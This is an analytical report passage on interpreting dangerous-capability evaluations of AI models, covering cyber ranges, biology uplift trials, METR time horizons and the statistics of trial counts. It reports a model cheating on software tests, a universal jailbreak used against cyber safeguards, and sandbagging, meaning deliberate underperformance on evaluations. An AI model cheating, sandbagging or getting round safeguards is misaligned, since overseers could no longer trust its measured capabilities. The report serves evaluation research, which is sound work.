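
> If x makes ten attempts at The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt and no active defenders, then x is capable of autonomous cyber-offence if and only if it completes all 32 steps in at least one attempt.

GPT-5.5 and both versions of Mythos Preview count as capable under this definition. If it required success in at least half the attempts, only the newer version of Mythos Preview would qualify, although ten attempts are too few to measure the rates precisely. Requiring only one success suits cases where the attacker can keep trying, while the higher threshold would suit cases where the attacker expects the victim to repair the network after the first failure.

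An average number of steps is harder to use. In a 32-step attack, a system that always stops at step 16 has the same average as one that completes half its attempts and fails the rest at the start, but only the second can finish the attack. An evaluator who wants to base R on partial progress therefore needs the results of each attempt and a reason to think the completed steps are the ones that matter.

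The "if and only if" is also too strong if the evaluators treat their results as a lower bound on what a model can do. AISI described its results on a harder range this way, and OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation the same way, because prompting methods and scaffolds keep improving. On this view, the laboratory should say only that completing the range shows the capability. A system that fails to complete it would be left undetermined, including Opus 4.6 if none of its attempts reached the last step.

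OpenAI's definition of High gives another reason to treat passes and failures differently. It offers alternative ways to qualify, so evaluators need a separate test for each. Let T₁ be an attempt at a range and R₁ completing it, and let T₂ be an attempt at an exploit test and R₂ passing it. The matching sentences are:

T₁(x) → (R₁(x) → High(x))

T₂(x) → (R₂(x) → High(x))

(T₁(x) and T₂(x)) → ((not R₁(x) and not R₂(x)) → not High(x))

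Under these sentences, a system that passes the range test but fails the exploit test is High. This is not a contradiction, because failing one test no longer implies that the system lacks the capability. The third sentence is doubtful, because OpenAI writes that a model removes bottlenecks "including by" the kinds of automation it lists, which suggests that there may be other ways. If so, a system could fail both tests and still be High.

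### Irregular's capability levels

The Last Ones tests one long attack. The testing laboratory Irregular instead starts with many separate tasks, each with a known level of difficulty. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* sets out the method:

1. Run every task several times in a controlled environment, because AI systems perform inconsistently.
2. Calculate the percentage of successful attempts at each level of difficulty.
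3. Plot these percentages against difficulty. The curve usually starts near 100%, drops through a middle zone and ends near zero.
4. Choose a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and find the difficulty at which the curve crosses it. That difficulty is the system's capability level.

As a reduction sentence, with one version for each difficulty *d*:

> If x attempts all the tasks of difficulty d several times in a controlled environment, then x has capability level d or higher if and only if it succeeds in at least 10% of attempts.

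Irregular acknowledges that reducing the curve to one number loses information, but thinks that many decisions need such a number. The result can depend heavily on the preset rate. Systems E and F, the imaginary pair with identical average scores, are an example. E's success rate falls from 100% on one-step tasks to 0% on four-step tasks, and F's only from 70% to 55%. With the number of steps as the measure of difficulty and straight lines between the points, their levels are:

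| Preset success rate | Level of E | Level of F |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8 | Beyond 4 |
| 60% | 2.8 | 3 |
| 80% | 2.4 | Below 1 |

At 10% or 60%, F is the more capable system. At 80%, E is.

For cyber-offence a low success rate seems right, since an attacker who succeeds 10% of the time needs only 22 independent attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. But a system with a 10% success rate at some level of difficulty might have a 10% chance on each task, or it might always solve one task in ten and never solve the rest. Repeated attempts help the attacker only in the first case. The success rates on individual tasks show which case applies, so evaluators would do well to publish them alongside the level.

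The method can also produce a contradiction if a system does better on tasks that are supposed to be harder. Suppose it succeeds in 8% of attempts at difficulty 3 and 12% at difficulty 4. The reduction sentences then imply both that it has level 4 or higher and that it doesn't have level 3 or higher. The evaluator could run more attempts, in case the difference is due to chance, or reconsider whether the level 4 tasks are harder for an AI system, since difficulty for people is only a guide.

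Irregular judges danger through threat modelling, which means working out what an attacker would need to cause a particular harm. A capability level is not itself a measure of danger. There are usually several ways to carry out an attack, each requiring a different combination of skills, and a system poses the risk if it meets all the requirements of at least one combination. For example, an attack on a large company might require either level 3 in exploitation and level 2 in lateral movement (getting from one compromised machine to others), or level 4 in writing deceptive emails and level 3 in lateral movement. A system with level 2 in exploitation, level 3 in lateral movement and level 4 in deceptive emails would pose the risk because it meets the second set of requirements, even though it doesn't meet the first.

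This approach is close to Carnap's separation of fact and convention. The measured levels stay the same if someone revises the threat model, so evaluators don't have to repeat the tests. Its weakness is that it assumes a system with all the required skills can combine them. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but got less far on The Last Ones, so measuring skills separately may overstate what a system can do in one long attack.

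### Amazon's verdict on Nova 2.0 Lite

Krishna and colleagues tested Nova 2.0 Lite, a reasoning model released by Amazon, against Amazon's cyber threshold and concluded that the model did not cross it.

The evaluation began with automated benchmarks. The model scored above 85% on general tests of security knowledge. On Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag exercises, it improved on an earlier Amazon model by 7.5%, which would be three exercises if the figure is in percentage points. The gains came mainly on exercises rated easy or very easy, and the model depended heavily on guidance. In several harder exercises it identified the flaw but could not turn it into a working attack.

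Expert testers then used Hack The Box, a platform with networks of deliberately vulnerable machines. Some of the exercises were private, so the model could not have seen their solutions. The testers first let the model work alone, then gave it more context where it failed, and finally had a person work with it interactively. Krishna and colleagues report a marginal improvement in cloud security testing, within 10% of a human baseline, on measures that included time saved and efficiency of attack.

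With T and R filled in from their account, the reduction sentence is:

> If experts test x on Hack The Box, first on its own, then with added context where it failed, and finally as an assistant, then x crosses the threshold if and only if it gives moderately skilled people a material uplift that would enable them to find and exploit novel high-value vulnerabilities.

The result after "if and only if" nearly repeats the threshold, so the sentence doesn't tell another evaluator what to look for. The comparison with the human baseline comes closest to an observable result, but Krishna and colleagues don't state what improvement would have counted as crossing the threshold. They also don't give the number of machines or attempts. Another laboratory could run the same kind of test on the same model and reach the opposite verdict without either group having made an identifiable mistake.

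Another difference is that the threshold concerns non-experts, while the verdict concerns "moderately skilled actors" and "novel" vulnerabilities. If a model helped complete beginners exploit well-known flaws in valuable systems, it could cross the threshold as first stated, yet the verdict would still be true of it.

A trial with non-experts would fit the threshold better. Amazon commissioned a large study for its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threshold. Nemesys Insights, an outside evaluator, ran it with nearly 800 participants and found a meaningful uplift in the technical side of planning radiological attacks, though it judged the model below the overall threshold. A cyber version could give beginners a set of vulnerable machines, let half the beginners use the model, and compare how many attacks each group completed. Krishna and colleagues name outside reviewers for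 the weapons tests and the automated research tests, but none for the cyber tests.

Some of their explanations also mix capability with propensity. They describe the model's failure to go further in one exercise as following "responsible security testing practices", and suggest that its skills naturally fit defensive work. Stopping shows restraint only if the model could have continued, in which case it is not evidence that the model lacked the skill. In some cases, the records of what it attempted might show whether it held back or was unable to continue.

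The verdict on Nova 2.0 Lite is still probably right. A model that improves mostly on easy exercises, needs guidance and struggles to produce working exploits is unlikely to let a beginner find and exploit high-value flaws. The vagueness of R would matter much more for a model closer to the threshold. Amazon also treats the results as evidence about Nova Act, an agent product that runs on a custom version of the model. In Carnap's terms, Amazon assumes that the custom version belongs to the same kind as Nova 2.0 Lite.

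### Words that no test condition represents

OpenAI uses the word "hardened" in both of its thresholds, but The Last Ones has no defender who notices the attack and responds. Irregular's method has no condition for defences either, though an evaluator could make them part of a task's difficulty. Amazon comes somewhat closer, because its testers checked separately whether the model could create malware that gets past modern defences. AISI's hardened range, Zero Energy, is probably closer to the meaning of the word.

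An evaluator could replace "hardened" with specific, observable conditions. For example, the machines might have every security update issued more than 30 days before the test, and defenders might disconnect any machine within an hour of an alert. People could still argue that real defenders are faster or slower, but they could check this by measuring response times at actual companies.

None of the three protocols fully reproduces "real-world" conditions, because evaluators may not attack other people's networks. Simulated networks lack the forgotten machines, odd configurations and ordinary users of a working company, which might make an attack either easier or harder. Evaluators can test real software on their own equipment, as OpenAI did when Astra escaped from a hardened browser. That test is closer to "real-world" and "hardened" than a range full of weak machines, but breaking out of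 a browser is only one part of an operation.

The Last Ones comes closest to an "end-to-end" test, since a model has to complete all 32 steps in a single attempt. Still, a criminal operation also involves choosing a victim, avoiding investigators and turning access into money, and a military one involves deciding what to damage and when. Amazon's testers let the model work autonomously in networks with several machines, but did not say how much of an operation it had to complete. Irregular looks for combinations of skills that would make a whole operation possible, so the end-to-end claim depends on the threat model.

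Other words cause similar problems. "Many" requires success on different systems, while repeated runs on one range show only that the model can repeat its success there. A range with a planned sequence of steps is a poor test of "novel strategies" unless the evaluators give credit for routes they didn't plan. To show that a model "removes existing bottlenecks" to larger cyber operations, evaluators need to know what currently limits human attackers. Automation could change a great deal if attackers are short of skilled people, but it might change little if they are mainly short of ways to launder the proceeds.

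### One system under all three protocols

The protocols could easily give different results for the same system. A system G that completes each step of a 32-step attack with probability 0.9, independently of the other steps, would complete the whole attack with probability 0.9³², or about 3.4%. In ten attempts, it would succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 0.034)¹⁰, or about 30%. So G would probably fail The Last Ones under the "at least once" rule.

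Under Irregular's method, G's classification depends on what counts as a task. If each task resembles one step of the attack, G succeeds 90% of the time, far above the required 10%. If the whole attack is one difficult task, G succeeds only 3.4% of the time and falls short.

In a trial like Amazon's, G would fail about three steps in each attack. A moderately skilled person might get past those three and finish the attack with much less work than usual. If the attack depended on novel high-value vulnerabilities, G would cross the threshold as worded in the verdict. A beginner who couldn't repair any of the failed steps would have only G's 3.4% chance of success per attempt, so G might not cross the threshold as Amazon first states it. But a beginner who could make 100 attempts would have a 97% chance of at least one success if failed attempts alerted nobody. Under the range's token limit,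 100 attempts could use up to 10 billion tokens.

If all three reduction sentences define the same phrase, "capable of autonomous cyber-offence", they contradict each other when applied to G. The test results are consistent. G often fails to finish long attacks alone, but it is good at their individual steps and useful to a person who can correct its mistakes. It is safest to report these three descriptions separately and state which one a threshold refers to. OpenAI's "without human intervention" refers to what G does alone, while Google's "uplift" includes what a skilled partner can do with it.

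A small improvement could also change how G is classified. If its success rate per step rose from 90% to 95%, it would complete the whole attack 19% of the time and pass the "at least once" rule in about 88% of ten-attempt tests. Irregular's method would then also place it at the level of the whole attack. These figures are only illustrative, because real steps are unlikely to be equally hard or independent. But a laboratory that tracks only completed attacks could see almost none for several generations of models and then a sudden rise, even if the individual skills had improved steadily.

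### Test results and the risk of real attacks

In *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, a July 2026 review, Siddik (2026) defines a model as cyber-capable if, with a scaffold that lets it act as an agent, it can perform offensive security tasks such as finding flaws, exploiting them and moving through a network. Siddik calls this definition operational because evaluators can apply it with tasks and benchmarks. He also warns that the benchmarks "do not estimate real-world autonomous cyber risk" and that they differ in their tasks, scaffolds and criteria for success.

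The definition sets no minimum success rate, so Nova 2.0 Lite probably counts as cyber-capable under it, even though it is below Amazon's threshold. Choosing a minimum rate would not be easy. ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks in the review, has 898 tasks in which an agent receives an input that triggers a flaw and must turn it into a working attack. The best reported results were 157 successes (17%) for Claude Mythos Preview and 120 (13%) for GPT-5.5. If an evaluator treated the tasks as equally difficult, both models would pass at a preset minimum of 10%, but only Mythos Preview would pass at 15%. But on The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview had the same result.

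A score can also depend on whether the model is given information that a real attacker may not have. In an early experiment that Siddik cites, GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of critical, publicly known flaws when it received their official descriptions, and 7% when it did not. Estimating the risk from real attackers would require knowing how often they have such descriptions and how many systems are still unpatched when the descriptions are published.

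Siddik's warning applies most to thresholds like Google's, which include expected harm in the definition. A benchmark can show that an attack has become easier, but evaluators need other evidence to estimate the number of attackers, their choice of victims and the quality of the defences. OpenAI's action-based thresholds are less affected, because a model can have the ability to break into hardened systems even if nobody uses it to do so. This makes them easier to test, but a company still needs a forecast to decide how much protection the capability calls for.

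Siddik also thinks evaluators should pay more attention to the test environment. They often treat the agent's tools, memory, privileges and internet access as background, although these partly determine what it can do. He recommends that they record the objective and its limits, list every tool, password and route to the internet, and test those routes before the run. Evaluators need this record for safety and to know what T was. Anthropic found that one outside test environment had live internet access even though the prompt described it as an offline simulation, so an evaluator who copied the conditions from the prompt into a reduction sentence would have stated them incorrectly.

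## Tested systems that remain undecided

Evaluators can follow a protocol exactly and record every test condition, yet still be unable to tell whether a system has a dangerous capability. They may have run too few trials to know how often the system succeeds, or they may know its success rate but not have decided what rate counts as having the capability. Some tests are also too easy or too hard to distinguish between the systems being compared.

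### How many failures rule a capability out

No number of failures proves that a system will never succeed. Evaluators can show only that it succeeds rarely, and they have to say what "rarely" means. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, treat this as a statistical test. The evaluator chooses a threshold rate p₀, runs *n* independent trials and counts the successes, *k*. She then works out how likely *k* or fewer successes would be if the true rate were exactly p₀:

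P(*k* or fewer) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) p₀^*i* (1 − p₀)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = 0 to *k*

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* trials succeed. If the probability is 5% or less, she concludes with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p₀.

With no successes, the sum is (1 − p₀)^*n*, so the highest success rate that *n* straight failures do not rule out at the 5% level is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) also uses this formula as its benchmark for rare events. For ten failures, the formula gives 26%, so a system that failed all ten attempts at a cyber range might still succeed about one time in four.

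| Rate to exclude | Trials needed with no success | Trials needed with one success | Trials needed with no success, for each of ten capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 51 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 104 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 528 |

The last column uses the Bonferroni correction, which Bukkapatnam and Karuturi include for evaluators who test several capabilities at once. The correction divides the 5% risk of error among the capabilities. Without it, a system exactly at the threshold on ten capabilities would have about a 40% chance of being wrongly cleared on at least one, if the ten tests were independent.

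These are minimum numbers, and a test that uses them can easily fail to show that a system is below the threshold even when it is. A system with a true success rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of no successes in 59 trials, so in nearly half of such tests the evaluator couldn't exclude a rate of 5%. Systems closer to the threshold need more trials. *KinyaMed* (2026), a paper about a medical language dataset, calculates how many cases are needed for at least an 80% chance of showing that a system catches more than 91% of critical cases. The number is 145 if the true rate is 97%, and 1,535 if it is 93%.

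Bukkapatnam and Karuturi reduce the number of trials with a sequential test, in which the evaluator checks the evidence after every trial and stops once it is strong enough. They report that this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. For example, to distinguish a 5% success rate from a 1% rate with at most a 5% chance of error in either direction, a fixed test needs 181 trials, and the evaluator accepts the 1% rate if there are four or fewer successes. A sequential test would stop after about 107 trials on average if the true rate were 1%. The evaluator has to set the stopping rule beforehand, because repeating the fixed test until it gives the desired answer would raise the risk of error.

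The choice of p₀ should depend on how often an attacker can try. If an attacker can make 100 independent attempts and the evaluator wants the chance of even one success to stay below 10%, the success rate per attempt has to be below about 0.105%. Ruling out a rate that high takes 2,844 failures in a row. The evaluator needs about 28 trials for each attempt the attacker can make, however many that is. Few laboratories would pay for that many trials on a range that allows 100 million tokens per run. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials to support their negative findings, given the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

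More informative tasks may be a cheaper solution than more trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures a result by how far it should shift the odds between two hypotheses. Kaur writes about tests for harmful answers, but the arithmetic also applies to failed attacks. If the success rate is *q*₁ for a capable system and *q*₀ for an incapable one, *n* independent failures multiply the odds that the system is capable by:

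[(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]^*n*

If capable systems solve a task 90% of the time and incapable ones 10%, one failure divides the odds that a system is capable by nine, and two failures by 81. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 failures divide those odds by only 1.3. The hard part is justifying the 90%. Evaluators can estimate it from systems they already know to be capable, but Barnett and Thiergart's doubts about proxy tasks apply to any new system.

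A low measured rate also applies only to the conditions of the test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) lists the inability to establish upper bounds on capabilities as a fundamental limitation of evaluations. The statistical test does give an upper bound, but only on how often the system succeeds with the prompt, scaffold and budget used.

### A few successes in a few trials

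One genuine success is enough if the protocol only requires showing that a system can do a task. If the protocol requires a minimum success rate, a few trials give only a rough estimate. GPT-5.5 and the April version of Claude Mythos Preview each completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the true success rate. Both models are therefore undecided under a rule requiring success in at least half of attempts. The later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and is also undecided, because its interval runs from 26% to 88%.

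These results also don't show that the later version was better. *Skill Roulette* (2026), a study of how coding agents use optional sets of instructions, calculates that with ten trials per condition, a difference between two success rates must be at least 40 percentage points to be statistically significant. The two versions' success rates differ by 30 percentage points.

### Trials that share a difficulty

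All these calculations assume that trials are independent, meaning that if the evaluator knew the success rate, learning the outcome of one trial wouldn't help predict another. Repeated attempts at the same tasks often violate this assumption.

Suppose 299 failures consist of 13 attempts at each of 23 tasks. If the system either always solves a given task or never does, the 12 repeats of each task add no information, and the evaluator has only 23 independent results. Those results rule out only that the system can solve more than about 12% of tasks of this kind, whereas 299 independent failures would have ruled out more than about 1%.

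Real systems fall partway between these extremes. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models perform long tasks, runs each task six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Statisticians often approximate the number of independent trials that such data are worth as:

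*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on each of the mixed tasks, ρ would be about 0.67, and six runs of one task would provide only as much information as 1.4 independent trials. An evaluator with 600 runs would learn far more about the overall success rate by running 600 different tasks once each than by running 100 tasks six times each.

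New tasks help only if they differ substantially from one another. *KinyaMed* describes test items that its developers generated from a small set of seed phrases. Items from the same seed are correlated, so the effective sample size is closer to the number of seeds than to the number of items. A cyber laboratory would have the same problem if it produced hundreds of simulated networks by varying a few designs. Repeated runs are the right choice when the question is about one task, such as a single cyber range.

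### What success rate counts as having the capability

More trials don't help when the protocol fails to say what rate is high enough. METR's best-known measure shows how much this matters. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long people typically take, that the model completes half the time. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results, which can be written as:

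P(success) = σ(*c*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and *c* is the steepness of the curve. The 80% horizon is the 50% horizon halved 1.39/*c* times. If *c* is 0.6, for example, a model with a ten-hour horizon at 50% success has a two-hour horizon at 80%. If a framework set its threshold at "a working day of research without help", this model would be above it at 50% success and well below it at 80%.

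METR publishes figures for 50% and 80% success rates but not for 99%. It explains that a 99% figure would need many more tasks, that these would have to be very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. Lower thresholds also take fewer trials to confirm. Five successes in five independent trials show, at 95% confidence, that a success rate is above 50%. Showing that it is above 80% takes 14 successes in 14 trials, and showing that it is above 99% takes 299 in 299.

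OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives estimated success rates for agents on the company's own research work. By October 2026, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In a separate breakdown by type of work, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for the systems that run OpenAI's models. The agents would count as able to monitor training runs under a 50% threshold but would miss an 80% threshold by one percentage point.

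The number of attempts can matter as much as the required success rate. If a system has a 46% chance of completing a two-to-four-hour task on each attempt, three independent attempts give it an 84% chance of succeeding at least once. The extra attempts help only if someone can tell which one succeeded. An intruder usually knows, because a successful attack gives access to the machine, but a research manager may have to check all three results. A protocol therefore has to state both the required rate and the number of attempts.

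### The novice trial in a biology laboratory

The 153-participant trial that CSIS cites against the more alarming uplift study was careful, but it is consistent with both verdicts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. One group had the internet without AI tools, and the other also had the leading models of mid-2025, without safety classifiers. Participants received no technical instruction and could attempt each task as often as they liked.

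The main outcome was completing three tasks that model the essential steps in producing a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and making virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

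After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five laboratory tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any improvement at 85.5%. OpenAI's threshold for biology requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" but doesn't say how much assistance is meaningful. If any improvement counts, the models probably crossed the threshold, though the trial doesn't establish this. If "meaningful" means doubling the success rate, the trial leaves open whether they crossed it. If it means tripling the rate, the combined estimate is fairly good evidence that they didn't.

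The trial had too little statistical power because the work was harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw without AI, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They would have needed roughly 280 people in each group, nearly four times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with the same kind of test.

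A different choice of R might have produced a verdict. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. An evaluator who had chosen progress through the steps as the main outcome might have found uplift. But a developer or critic who chooses among these outcomes after seeing the data can find support for either answer, so the protocol has to specify the outcome beforehand. Hong and colleagues registered theirs in advance, which makes their inconclusive main result more credible than a favourable result picked afterwards.

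### An estimate on both sides of a numerical threshold

Even a numerical threshold can leave a system undecided. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress. In August 2026, the company said it did not believe its models had reached that point, and it gave METR 11 weeks inside the company to examine the claim. According to the main measurement in METR's November report, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models had improved on a combined benchmark index at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's overall best guess as about 2, with a possible range from 1.3 to 3.

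A rule based on the central estimate would classify 1.9 and 2 differently, although they are practically the same. If the whole interval must be above 2 to show a doubling, or below 2 to exclude one, METR has done neither. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who interpreted the report and Anthropic's policy as indicating that the threshold had already been crossed.

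Repeating the measurement might settle this for a cyber range, but it wouldn't here because there is only one history of Anthropic's progress. The estimate also depends on which models the evaluators include. According to thezvi, it rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when METR added recent internal models. The threshold also requires that automation plausibly explain much of the acceleration. METR attributed about 80% of it to AI, but Rodriguez notes that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning from the public version, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement on that point.

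### Tests that are too easy or too hard

Systems also remain undecided when they reach the top of a test's scale. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its public tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It had measured Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon as "at least 16 hours". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. (The measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol had a separate problem, because the model often cheated.) METR had already lengthened the test in January, when it increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026).

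To locate a model's horizon, evaluators need tasks it fails as well as tasks it solves. If it solves everything, a longer horizon always fits the data better than a shorter one, so no value of *h* fits best and the estimate has no upper limit. If it fails only a few tasks, there is a best value, but it is very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Even a model that solved all five of five tasks of a given length would show only, at 95% confidence, that it succeeds on more than 55% of tasks of the same length.

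On METR's estimate, Mythos Preview would be above a threshold set at a 50% horizon of eight hours. If the threshold were 40 hours, the model would be undecided, and extending the curve could not safely settle the question. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 AI systems and a more flexible curve, and found that the difficulty of a task for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether there is another flat stretch beyond 16 hours, where METR has almost no tasks.

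Errors in the human times add to the uncertainty. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for them might reduce the 50% horizons of the most capable models by about 30%, but it could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%. It thought the 80% horizons should perhaps rise by about 20%.

METR extended its tests again in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Long tasks are expensive to calibrate because METR pays people to complete most of its tasks to find out how long they take, and one attempt at a 40-hour task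 uses a week of an expert's time.

In one open-ended task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. A count of useful designs gives the same zero to a model that nearly produced one and a model that came nowhere near it, so it can't show how close a model is to a threshold. Graders could rate each design on a scale instead, if they agreed well enough on the ratings.

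Evaluators could close some of these gaps with tests of overlapping difficulty, which they also need for converting scores between tests. AISI's Zero Energy range clearly separates GPT-6 Astra from GPT-5.6 Sol, but its results show little about how much harder a network would have to be to stop Astra, or how much easier it would have to be for Sol to break in.

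## Systems tested under conditions that were not met

A clear trial result doesn't show whether a system has a capability if the trial didn't meet a condition in the capability's definition. Carnap's reduction sentence, T(x) → (Cap(x) ↔ R(x)), determines whether system x has the capability only if the test conditions T are met. Suppose a system fails a 32-step cyber range because a content filter blocked its commands at step 3. If T includes "with safeguards off", the system stays undetermined, as though nobody had tested it. Likewise, if T requires that the system has never seen the exercise, a system that memorised the solution remains undetermined even if it passes.

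Now suppose the evaluators wrote T as only "attempts the range with up to 100 million tokens", because they assumed no filter would be running. The filtered run satisfies T as written, so the sentence classifies the system as not capable. An unmet condition leaves the system unclassified if it was written into the test conditions, but may lead to a wrong classification if it was only assumed. A wrong classification is usually worse, because people have less reason to re-examine a system that has already been classified.

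Writing a condition into a test protocol helps only if evaluators can tell whether it was met. They can confirm that safeguards were off by checking the settings, but it is much harder to confirm that the system did its best.

### Refusals and active safeguards

A chart in OpenAI's safety report on the GPT-5.6 models shows an older model, GPT-5.4, scoring 65% on the tacit-knowledge test in biology, below the indicative threshold of 80%. In the chart, refusals and deliberately incomplete answers count as failures. With those counted as successes, as OpenAI also counted them for Astra, GPT-5.4 scores 83.8%.

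The gap of 18.8 percentage points consists of questions that the model didn't properly answer. If it had done as well on those as on the rest, its score would have been 65/81.2, or 80.0%, which is right on the threshold. This is a guess, because the questions it declined may have been harder or easier than average. A protocol that counts refusals as wrong answers puts GPT-5.4 below the threshold, while one that requires an answer to every question leaves it unclassified.

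The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American developer Reflection AI, gives Beam's refusal rate on one set of advanced biology questions, along with its accuracy on the questions it answered. On three other biology tests, the company scored refusals as wrong and didn't count them separately. Anyone can download Beam and try to train the refusals away. If Beam refused many questions on those three tests, its scores understate how well it would do with the refusals removed.

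Safeguards outside the model can have a much larger effect. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, on a set of cybersecurity tasks called CyberGym. With nothing blocked, the model solved 83.6% of them. OpenAI then attacked its own safeguards with the best universal jailbreak it had found, a single technique that gets past refusals on many different requests. Under this attack, the model at first solved 10.0% of the tasks with the safeguards running, and it solved none after OpenAI strengthened them. The jailbreak itself hardly weakened the model, which still solved 83.0% when OpenAI used the jailbreak with blocking off.

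The same weights therefore score 83% or 0%, depending on a setting that a carelessly written protocol might omit. The 0% applies only to customers who use the particular jailbreak that OpenAI found and blocked, even though its automated search for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 GPU hours. The 83% is closer to what a thief with a copy of the weights would get.

### Weak elicitation

Protocols often name the scaffold without specifying how good it has to be. Reflection AI tested Beam on 50 capture-the-flag challenges from Irregular, allowing up to 1,000 commands on each and using its own scaffold, which it had not tuned for cybersecurity. It acknowledges that the score depends on the scaffold as much as on the model, and that a stronger scaffold could raise it materially. It still rated Beam's effect on cyber-offence as Limited, because it thought performance dropped too much between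 medium and hard challenges for a better scaffold to matter.

Beam's pattern of failures gives some reason to doubt that its score reflects its ability. Most of the models in the comparison solved all or nearly all of the 14 easy challenges. Beam solved only nine, yet it solved the second-highest number of hard ones. A system that simply lacks skill should fail on hard challenges before it fails on easy ones, so something else may explain Beam's five easy failures. It might have had trouble with the tools or been unlucky. It might also have refused, since Reflection trained it to turn down some cyber requests and scored anything short of the correct flag as a failure. The records of those five attempts would probably show which. If the same problem affected the harder challenges, Beam's score understates its ability.

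The gain from better elicitation varies widely between tests. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, models design DNA sequences and evaluators compare them with those from a free design program. GPT-5.5 won 13.8% of the comparisons. GPT-5.5 Pro, which spends more computation on each answer, won 16.5%, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol won 13.7%. Extra computation helped more on this test than a new generation of model, although all three scores were far below the indicative threshold of 90%. In a test of predicting which proteins bind to a target, the Pro version did no better than the ordinary one (0.0% against 0.4%). On AISI's cyber ranges, by contrast, performance was still rising at the largest budgets AISI tried.

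OpenAI found that when models had to improve a small language model, higher reasoning effort sometimes lowered their scores because they optimised too narrowly for the test. An evaluator therefore can't satisfy a condition such as "with good elicitation" just by choosing the highest setting. She has to try several settings and report the best, and someone else might later find a better one.

Protocols rarely include the condition that evaluators set up the test correctly. OpenAI published health scores for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and corrected them on 22 September because it had misconfigured the tests. Until then, the published scores looked like ordinary results.

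### Sandbagging

A system may have good tools, plenty of time and no filter, and still fail a test deliberately, which evaluators call sandbagging. The unmet condition is that the system tries. Harding and Sharadin include this condition in their definition, but most protocols leave it as an assumption. Sandbagging is much harder to check for than refusal, because an evaluator can usually see a refusal, while a deliberate wrong answer may look exactly like an honest one. The Frontier Model Forum lists checking whether a low score reflects either of them as an industry good practice.

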